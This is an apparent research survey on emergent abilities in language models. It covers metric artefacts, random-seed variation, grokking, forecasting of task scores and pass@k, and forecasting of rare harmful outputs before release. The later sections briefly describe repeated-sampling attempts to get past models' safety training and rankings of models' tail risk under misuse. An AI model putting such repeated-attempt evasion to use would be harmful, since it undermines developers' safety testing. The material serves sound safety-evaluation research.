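In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs first appeared. Rosie Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity needed for the task. Most runs still failed until the models were larger, so a chart with one run per size would probably put the threshold too high.

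The chance of success doesn't always change smoothly. In a task about forming English questions, the average over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when sentences that favour the correct grammatical rule reached 10% of one part of the training data. The chance can also fall as models get wider. On the counting task, average performance dropped over one range of sizes, even though the successful runs kept improving. This may explain some of the declines followed by recoveries that Wei cites, which rescaling a metric cannot remove.

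Exact match could have created the two groups by itself, since it magnifies small differences in per-digit accuracy when answers are long. The researchers therefore took the highest loss on any token in each answer and averaged it over the test problems. This metric cannot turn small differences in token loss into a large gap. If two runs differ by 3 on it, the largest difference in their loss on any token of an answer, averaged over the problems, is at least 3. The runs still formed two groups on this metric.

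They found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They made 80 copies, gave each new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and trained them on news mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some copies scored near 0% and the others at least 25%. A statistical test also rejected a single peak in the distribution of MMLU loss across copies (p < 0.001). But the groups differed mainly in whether the model answered with a valid letter, so the split concerns the exam's format more than knowledge of its subjects. The copies also shared most of their original weights, so they were not independent runs of the full training process.

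### Abrupt learning inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for a cause of such jumps inside the model. They used Pythia, a family of public models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model reads a list of numbers, then most of the same list again, and must supply the last number. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 training steps apart. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

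The probability curve alone is weak evidence, because it hides progress at very low probabilities. Activation patching gives better evidence. The researchers put the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the model from just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the item to be copied. The researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on the same prompt, so some improvement was likely, but the test still connects the jump to a specific change in the model.

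Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on an artificial task where the correct attention pattern was known. Loss on single output positions also fell abruptly in this task, even though loss, unlike probability, does not flatten out when probabilities are low. When they nudged attention towards the correct pattern from the start, the long plateau disappeared. They caution that their Pythia models are small and the tasks simple. Different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would look smoother.

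Competition for a model's limited capacity can also cause abrupt changes. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. Small models recalled almost none of the biographies, while models above a critical size soon recalled more than 60%. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text. Longer training barely helped models below the threshold. With biographies making up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

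Their explanation is that a well-trained model uses each extra unit of capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit lowers the loss on biographies by 1 until the model has stored them all, and lowers the loss on web text by 1/M when M units already serve that purpose. If biographies make up a share r of the data, they become worth learning when

r > (1 − r) / M

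For r = 0.1 this happens at M = 9, and for r = 0.2 at M = 4. The model stores no biographies below that point, and above it all new capacity goes to biographies until all of them are stored. The model's use of its capacity switches at one point even though the benefit of web text declines smoothly. Gu and colleagues used a fuller version of this theory to predict that the critical share follows a power law in model size, and confirmed it on the biographies and on facts from Wikipedia.

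### Words in a very small model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a sudden change in a model with only 3.6 million parameters that wrote Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Hong and Hong trained it with five seeds for 600 epochs, or passes through the data, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose sharply from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5. The number of different incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, but the loss curve showed no such break.

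Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. For each type of word, they calculated the dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. The dispersion is 1 for events that follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of independent random events. It fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. They regard this change as a sign of reorganisation in the model.

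Better spelling is enough to produce the flip. If each word is correct independently with probability q, the number of correct words out of 21 has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q). The dispersion, or variance divided by mean, is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones, so incorrect words have the higher dispersion once q exceeds 0.5. This doesn't explain a brief reversal near epoch 250, when the dispersion returned to about 1 while the counts differed most from a Poisson distribution.

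Hong and Hong's is the weakest of these cases. The other measures also contain cut-offs. A word is correct only if every letter is, and by default the model wrote the most likely character, so a tiny change in probabilities could alter the text that followed. A metric effect would look like this, with a smooth loss alongside sharp changes in word counts. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one architecture on one dataset and did not connect their measures to anything inside the model.

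### Grokking

In some cases, even the loss on new questions falls suddenly while a mechanism inside the model grows gradually. The classic example is grokking, reported by Alethea Power and colleagues in 2022, in which a model fits its training data early but starts answering new questions correctly only much later. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock (100 + 20 = 7). The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. Test loss also stayed high before dropping suddenly, so replacing accuracy with loss does not remove the jump.

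The researchers worked out how the trained model adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles of a and b. It does this at five frequencies, and the logit of each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, so they add up there and largely cancel at other values of c. Removing these frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

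This gave them two ways to track the mechanism during training. The restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the logits. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed.

| Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
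| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Forming the general mechanism |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding what it memorised |

The mechanism formed over thousands of epochs in which both training and test loss were flat. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights. This favours the general mechanism because it requires smaller weights than memorisation does.

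They could define these measures only after understanding the finished model, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as typical. The measures also did not let them predict when test accuracy would jump.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used a check that doesn't require knowing the network's final algorithm in advance. In 20 runs of a small network on addition modulo 31, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90% while the training loss varied by less than 8%. The loss didn't reflect the change because it measured confidence on pairs that the network already got right. For their check, the researchers fitted a separate output layer to the network's internal activations, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. The check still requires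 test questions with known answers, and the networks used an unusual training rule.

### What would show a change in the model?

A claim that the model itself changed sharply should hold under a continuous metric that separates right answers from wrong ones, such as a logit difference or log-odds. Neither a Brier score alone nor a probability that starts near zero is enough to support that claim.

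Repeated runs at each size would show whether the jump is due to luck. There need to be many runs, each plotted separately. If each run has a 10% chance of success at some size, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail, and the ability would seem out of reach at that size.

Researchers can distinguish a steep slope from a break by sampling more finely. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 80% between two model sizes. If the curve is smooth, testing sizes in between will divide the 70-point rise into smaller steps. If there is a break, nearly all of the rise will remain between two neighbouring models, however close in size they are. Researchers can also sample a training run more finely by saving the model more often.

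The last kind of evidence is a mechanism, ideally one that researchers can switch on or off to produce or remove the ability. Berti and colleagues consider finding a reorganisation inside the model stronger evidence of emergence than any accuracy curve. But a mechanism can form gradually, as in grokking, so finding one does not prove that the change inside the model was sudden.

| Case | Continuous metric | Repeated runs | Sampling | Mechanism |
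|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and C-Eval | Yes, bends at the same loss | One run per setting; three sizes agree | Every 43 billion tokens | Not identified |
| 40-digit addition | Yes, still two groups | 200 per size | Seven widths and eight depths | Minimum depth found, but no circuit |
| Repeating a list | Probability only, flat near zero | Ten per size | Mostly every 1,000 steps | Attention patterns, tested by patching |
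| Invented biographies | Yes, in held-out loss | For some settings | Shares of data in steps of 5 to 10 points | Capacity theory with a confirmed prediction |
| Shakespeare words | Partly, but based on right-or-wrong words | Five | Throughout training | Not identified |
| Addition modulo 113 | Yes, test loss also drops | Five in the main comparison | Throughout training | Yes, tested by removing frequencies |

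The strongest evidence for a mechanism comes from small models and from changes during training, but the dispute over emergent abilities is mostly about differences between large models of different sizes. Training hundreds of copies of a large model is too expensive, so developers normally see one outcome per size. Even if the chance of learning a dangerous ability rose smoothly with size, they could still see the ability appear all at once.

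## Can a jump in task scores be predicted from smaller models?

A developer who trains only one model at each size would still have some warning of a new ability if the scores of smaller models could be used to predict the next model's score. A smooth curve doesn't guarantee this. Suppose five models of increasing size score 0.03%, 0.09%, 2%, 37% and 78%. The curve through these points may be smooth, but someone who had seen only the first two scores would have had no reason to expect the last. Predicting a score requires a formula that fits the scores already measured and continues to hold for larger models.

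### Probability moving among the wrong answers

In their 2024 study of multiple-choice scoring, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each scoring step weakens the link between a score and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the rank correlation between score and compute across the models in a family. A rank correlation of 1 means the score rises with every increase in compute, and 0 means it has no tendency to rise or fall.

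On ARC Challenge, for example, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Turning log-probabilities into probabilities doesn't change how the models rank, so the rank correlations stayed the same. After renormalisation over the offered choices, only about 40% of the questions were above 0.75. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The metrics ranked in the same order in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic.

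The cause is that probability shifts among the wrong answers, which also affect the renormalised share. In this invented example with two options, the probability of the right answer doubles from each model to the next, but the probability of the wrong one changes irregularly.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
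| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Right answer's share of the two | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The steady doubling in the first row can't be recovered from the Brier score, because the score is computed from the renormalised shares. To predict any of the last three rows, a forecaster would also need to know how the wrong answer's probability changes with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong answers tend to gain probability together as compute grows, so such forecasts might be possible. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

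Part of the final drop, from shares to accuracy, follows from the correlation measure itself. Even if every model below some size gets a question wrong and every larger one gets it right, the rank correlation is at most about 0.87, and it falls below the 0.75 mark if the switch comes among the smallest or largest quarter of the models. This limit doesn't affect the fall from 90% to 40%, because both scores there are continuous. A high correlation also isn't enough to forecast the size at which a model will start to answer correctly.

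### Sampling until an answer succeeds

Written answers have no list of wrong options, so forecasters can work with the success rate directly if they can measure it in small models. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this called PassUntil. Instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance, they sample answers to a question until r of them succeed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is

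success rate ≈ r / K

The researchers sampled answers to each task until one or two were correct, and usually gave up after 100,000 attempts. This let them detect success rates of around 0.00001, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate that makes the observed result most probable, but stopping on a success makes it too high on average. If the true rate is 1%, the average estimate is 4.7% for r = 1 and 1.9% for r = 2. For r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias.

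The next step is a formula for how success should change with model size. Hu and colleagues start from the usual law for training loss, in which N is the number of parameters and i labels a token in the right answer:

loss on token i = cᵢ N^(−αᵢ) + L₀ᵢ

L₀ᵢ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. They assume that it is zero, because a good enough model could always answer correctly, and that α is the same for every token. The probability of a token is exp(−loss), and the probability of the whole answer is the product over its tokens, so the losses add up. Writing c for the sum of the cᵢ gives

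success = exp(−c N^(−α))

log(−log success) = log c − α log N

The second line is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. A forecaster can plot log(−log success) against log N for the small models, draw the line and read off the value for a larger one. The six invented models whose loss per token halves with every tenfold increase in size follow this formula exactly on a ten-token answer:

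| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| log(−log exact match) | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.92 | 0.22 | −0.47 | −1.16 |

The success rates of the first two models are enough to predict a rate of 0.73 for the sixth, which is 10,000 times larger than the second. But the first model succeeds on average about once in 22,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per model, a tester would almost certainly see no successes from the first and have about a 50% chance of seeing none from the second. The estimates can be rough, since a tester who measured the first model's rate as twice its true value would still predict 0.66 for the sixth.

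### How accurate were the predictions?

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on code mixed with text. They fitted the formula to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. One task was HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues had estimated pass@k. The other two came from BIG-Bench and involved dates and naming films from emojis.

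| Task | Real success rate | Prediction from the average rate | Prediction from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Dates, mixed models | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji films, mixed models | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Fitting each question separately helped in three of the four cases because questions improve at different rates. On one easy programming problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the largest of the six reached only 0.8%. A single curve fitted to the average score doesn't capture this difference. For questions with too few successes, Hu and colleagues used the loss on a correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

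The paper's abstract highlights the 0.05% relative error in the first row, but the errors in the other three rows are 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model used for fitting, and its highest success rate was 6%. These results show that the method can measure and extend a trend at very low success rates, but they do not test whether it can forecast the steep part of the curve.

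Small improvements are harder to detect on tasks where guessing can succeed. If guessing is right 25% of the time, a tester would need about 7 billion sampled answers before an improvement of 0.001 percentage points exceeded the usual margin of error. PassUntil therefore applies only where guessing almost never works. Even the emoji task had this problem. Some film titles are common words that appear in answers by accident, so Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 questions.

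### Curves that speed up

Hu and colleagues then tried the method on eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to follow an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight, the plot of log(−log success) bent downwards instead of following a straight line, so success grew faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three tasks lacked data points for the smallest models, which had no successes in 100,000 attempts.

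A common explanation for sudden improvement is that the task has many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula at its own speed, having many steps bends the line in the opposite direction. Early progress comes from the steps that improve fastest, and the slowest step limits later progress.

An alternative explanation is that a model contains several circuits, or internal routes to an answer, and the best one determines its success. In an invented example where two circuits both follow the formula exactly, the first starts out better but improves slowly, and the second improves quickly.

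| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log success, first route | 8 | 7 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| −log success, second route | 64 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Success by the better route | 0.03% | 0.09% | 1.8% | 37% | 78% |
| Forecast from models 1 and 2 | – | – | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

A tester with exact success rates for the first two models would predict 0.9% for the fifth, which scores 78%. More attempts wouldn't help, because the second route contributes almost nothing at those sizes. Adding the third model would show that the trend had changed, but a line through models 2 and 3 would still predict only 27% for the fifth.

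The evidence for this explanation is weak. A curve with two routes fitted the data better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable numbers. There were also only seven models and 20 questions per task. Hu and colleagues describe their own test of the idea as superficial, and they fitted these curves after the fact rather than predicting them. The example does show that neither a fine-grained metric nor a good fit to small models can rule out a later acceleration.

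### Forecasting benchmark scores

Most later work forecasts average benchmark scores, which matter more to developers than single rare successes. One approach first predicts the loss on the right answers, then converts it to accuracy. For *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They fitted one curve from model size and amount of data to loss, and a second, S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. They then predicted the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16. The predictions were within 2 points on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, and off by about 4 points on average.

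Bhagia and colleagues scored the full text of each answer option, because models that have to pick a letter don't show the ability until they have several billion parameters. They also report that accuracy is harder to predict on noisy benchmarks. Across ten benchmarks, the correlation between fluctuations in a small model's loss and the error in predicting accuracy from loss was 0.82. But without Winogrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33.

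Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy from compute, C:

−log accuracy = A / C^α

This formula has the same form as Hu and colleagues', with compute in place of model size. For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The average error on twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In a comparison on the paper's own data, two methods that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict accuracy had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the formula that predicts accuracy directly.

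Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. The two teams used different formulas and tasks of different difficulty. Krajewski and colleagues also extrapolated over a much shorter range, to models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those used for fitting. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and they report that forecasts become reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs by task. Their method therefore works best once models have begun to show an ability.

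In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave eight small models 100 attempts at each question. To account for differences among questions, they grouped those whose success rates had risen in similar ways. They set aside groups with no usable trend, forecast the rest, and used a smooth curve to convert the result into a score for the whole benchmark. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.55 points across eight benchmarks, and by 2.68 at most. Extrapolating average pass rates, as PassUntil does, gave an average error of 5.02 points and a maximum of 8.80.

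Xu and colleagues' average error doubled to 3.11 points on a model with a different architecture, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and their forecast for one benchmark was off by 8.11 points. The method also relies heavily on converting a forecast for some of the questions into a full score. On BBH, a collection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, only 53% of the questions were in the groups that the method could forecast. Xu and colleagues calibrated the conversion with existing models, such as one with 72 billion parameters. A developer about to train the most capable model yet would have no equally capable model for calibration.

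*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network rather than a fixed formula. The network is trained on the histories of public models to predict later accuracy from earlier accuracy and the losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve. The network can learn plateaus and declines that a fixed formula excludes, but only if similar ones occurred in its training data.

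### Tasks without a usable trend

These average errors look small partly because they come from popular benchmarks on which scores rise steadily. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, were noisy, had no trend or rose suddenly. A task counted as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so tasks with S-shaped curves were excluded even if a different formula might have fitted them.

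The same task could also give different results in two experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one experiment but followed a clean trend in another, which used different model architectures and a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second experiment only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer can't assume that a published curve will hold for a new series of models.

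Poor tuning of small models may explain some of the irregularity. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), fits a law for training loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fit accurately predicted the loss of larger models when it used 256 combinations of training settings per size, but no law was visible with only 4. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings, so the effect of a poorly chosen setting can be mistaken for an effect of size. But the experiment tested predictions of loss, not task scores, and the researchers still consider it impossible to remove every irregularity in task scores by changing the metric.

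Predicting ability from loss also requires assuming that models with the same loss have the same abilities. Lourie and Cho's team assumes this for models trained on the same data. Xu and colleagues found exceptions even with the same data. At equal training loss, smaller models sometimes outscored larger ones on the Chinese exam C-Eval, and changing how the learning rate fell during training changed scores on GSM8K. Berti and colleagues add that the link between loss and ability can disappear when test material differs from the training data.

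### Forecasting a single training run

Even a perfect formula for the average model would miss random variation between runs, such as the differences in timing that Baherwani and colleagues found between random seeds. Size alone can't predict those differences, but a signal inside the model might.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the onset of induction could be predicted in 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Induction is the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and it depends on an attention head that attends to the previous token. The time when this head formed predicted when induction would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

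The warning sign can also appear in models that never gain the ability. Howe trained ten models that had no way to learn induction, using an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The head formed in all ten, so the simple signal gave ten false alarms. A rule that combined this signal with other parts of the mechanism gave none. To use either one, researchers must know how the ability works before it appears, which they rarely do for abilities of large models.

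### What is known about the largest models

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, according to Krajewski and colleagues. The forecast covered only a subset of the problems, according to Xu and colleagues, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not predict some other abilities.

Outside researchers would struggle to repeat this with the strongest models of 2026 because they often don't know how much compute was used in training. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no training compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Developers know their own figures, but pre-training compute may no longer be enough to predict scores. Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after pre-training and warn that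 later stages, such as training on instructions or human preferences, can change the scores and may require new terms in the formula.

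## What does a success rate over many attempts reveal or hide?

Forecasts of benchmark scores are usually forecasts of pass@1, the average success rate in a single attempt. That average doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks in a test and never solves the others has the same pass@1 as a model that solves every task half the time.

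| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@10 (at least one success in ten) | 50% | 99.9% |
| pass^10 (ten successes in ten) | 50% | 0.1% |

Telling these models apart requires two runs of the test. On the second run, the steady model solves the same tasks again, while the erratic one solves only about half of the tasks it solved the first time.

More attempts can also change which model scores higher. Suppose one model always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task 10% of the time. The first model scores higher with up to three attempts per task, but with four, the second overtakes it with a pass@4 of 34%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of reversal in safety tests that put the same harmful requests to five models up to 10,000 times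 each. Models that looked safe after one answer per request often did not after thousands, and two of them switched order in the safety ranking after about 1,000.

### Why the average improves more slowly than any one problem

On a single problem with success rate p, the failure rate after k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averages over whole test sets behave differently. Researchers who gave models many attempts at mathematics problems, or made many attempts to get past models' safety training, found a power law:

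−log(average success rate) ≈ a k^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the average failure rate, so every tenfold increase in attempts divides the failure rate by about the same factor. In a 2025 study of repeated attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difference to a small group of problems with very low success rates. The table illustrates this with invented success rates.

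| Failure rate after k attempts | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, p = 50% | 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| One problem, p = 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Average over problems with p spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

The last row equals 1/(k + 1), although each problem in the average follows its own exponential. The easy problems are solved early. Of those still unsolved after 100 attempts, 95% have a success rate below 3% per attempt.

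Whether a power law appears depends on how many problems have success rates near zero. Suppose that for small p the density of problems is close to C p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, only small values of p matter, and there (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−kp). This gives

average failure rate ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) exp(−kp) dp ≈ C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, doesn't depend on k. Evenly spread success rates have C = 1 and b = 1, so the failure rate is about 1/k. With b = 0.5, more problems lie near zero, and ten times as many attempts divide the failure rate by only 3.2. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this shape.

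*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that the average failure rate falls faster than any power law when very hard problems are scarce enough, which holds if the density near zero is at most C exp(−c/p^α), with c and α positive. Schaeffer and colleagues had seen one model's failure rate fall faster than the power law in safety tests. Every request had succeeded at least once within the allowed attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the fall.

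A power law can't continue forever on a real benchmark, because the number of problems is finite. Once k is much larger than 1/p for the hardest problem, the average failure rate falls exponentially too. If the model can never solve some problems, the average failure rate levels off above zero.

### Predicting 10,000 attempts from 100

The standard estimate of pass@k needs at least k attempts at every problem. A tester who can afford 100 attempts per problem but wants to know pass@10,000 has to extrapolate, and most have done so by fitting a straight line to the power law on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points on this line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and that some are much noisier than others. The line may also follow the wrong part of the curve.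 Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure rate is

0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2

The failure rate falls from 95% for one attempt to 12% for ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives a failure rate of 0.03% for 10,000 attempts, but the formula gives 0.8%, about 30 times as much. The difference arises because the formula's second term contributes little at first but makes up almost all of the failure rate after many attempts.

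Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, to the problems' success rates and average 1 − (1 − p)^k over it. They also use more of their attempts on the hardest problems, which determine the result when k is large. Their formula for the best allocation assumes the success rates are known and gives the most attempts to problems with p = 1/(2k), or 0.5% for k = 100. In all their tests, the method's predictions were at least as accurate as those of earlier methods.

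However, a beta distribution always has a power-law shape near zero. The method therefore assumes the shape that a long extrapolation depends on most, and a few attempts per problem can't test that assumption. It also assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from failed attempts.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

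A developer may test a model on thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on realistic conversations to estimate how it will behave in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that direct tests of this kind lose resolution when the behaviour is rare enough. If one query in a hundred million triggers a failure, a test of a million queries has a 99% chance of missing it, but ten billion user queries will trigger it about a hundred times.

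Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by replacing the yes-or-no result with a probability: how often the model would show the behaviour if it answered that query again and again. Two queries that have never produced the behaviour may have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001, and the difference helps to predict what a larger set of queries would contain. The method has four steps:

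1. Estimate the probability p for each test query and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no floor or ceiling.
2. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher.
3. Fit a straight line to those ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, by setting S(ψ) to 1/n.

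The last step gives the forecast for the worst of n queries:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

| Number of queries, n | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log p for the worst query | 13.8 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| p for the worst query | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

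A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly never see the behaviour. A set of 100,000 queries is forecast to include one that triggers it in 18% of its answers.

Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries per topic to compare forecasts with outcomes. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. For a wider range of sizes, they report 72%. They also report an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Fitting a normal distribution to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

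Most of these experiments tested whether a model would write one fixed piece of text, because the probability of a given text takes little compute to calculate. In real misuse, a model can give the same information in many different words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each query. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

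Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries triggers a behaviour with probability 0.00001, no single query looks dangerous, but the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 63%. Forecasts of this kind of combined risk from 1,000 queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) identifies two assumptions behind the method. The line must stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test queries must include the kinds of query that will produce the highest scores in use. The second assumption is easy to violate. If one query in 20,000 is of a particularly risky kind, a test of 900 queries has a 96% chance of containing none, while 90,000 queries have a 99% chance of containing at least one.

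They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues, only 34% of forecasts were too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis can explain both results. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually pushes the forecast up, a curved tail can push it either way, and a kind of query missing from the sample pushes it down. A developer therefore can't assume that errors in the forecast will overstate the risk. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, no one has yet tested the method against attackers who change their queries after seeing how a model responds.

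To reduce the error, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model instead of changing the forecast. They train it until its highest scores lie closer to a line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

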